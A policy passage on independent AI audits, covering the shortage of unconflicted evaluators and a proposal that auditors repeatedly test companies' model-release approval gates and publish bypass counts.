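Firms without such ties may be hard to find. METR evaluated one of Anthropic's models without pay, although Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. But Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that administration officials have distrusted some of the best-suited evaluators because of their links to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favor slowing AI development. Few qualified auditors will be left if officials reject these specialists and critics also reject the big consultancies.

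Companies can design their own release controls and still be checked by an outside auditor, as long as the auditor tests whether the controls work instead of comparing the company's tools with a list. She can look for accounts that can deploy without anyone else's approval and try to get past the gate, as an internal tester would, whether the company built the gate or uses free software. The auditor should choose which ways around the gate to test and when, and she should repeat the tests over several months, since a gate that works during an announced visit may be off the following week.

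The company could then publish how many accounts were able to deploy without anyone else's approval and how many high-tier changes bypassed approval. These numbers would give an attacker almost no help, and if they rose between audits, a board committee would know to ask why.
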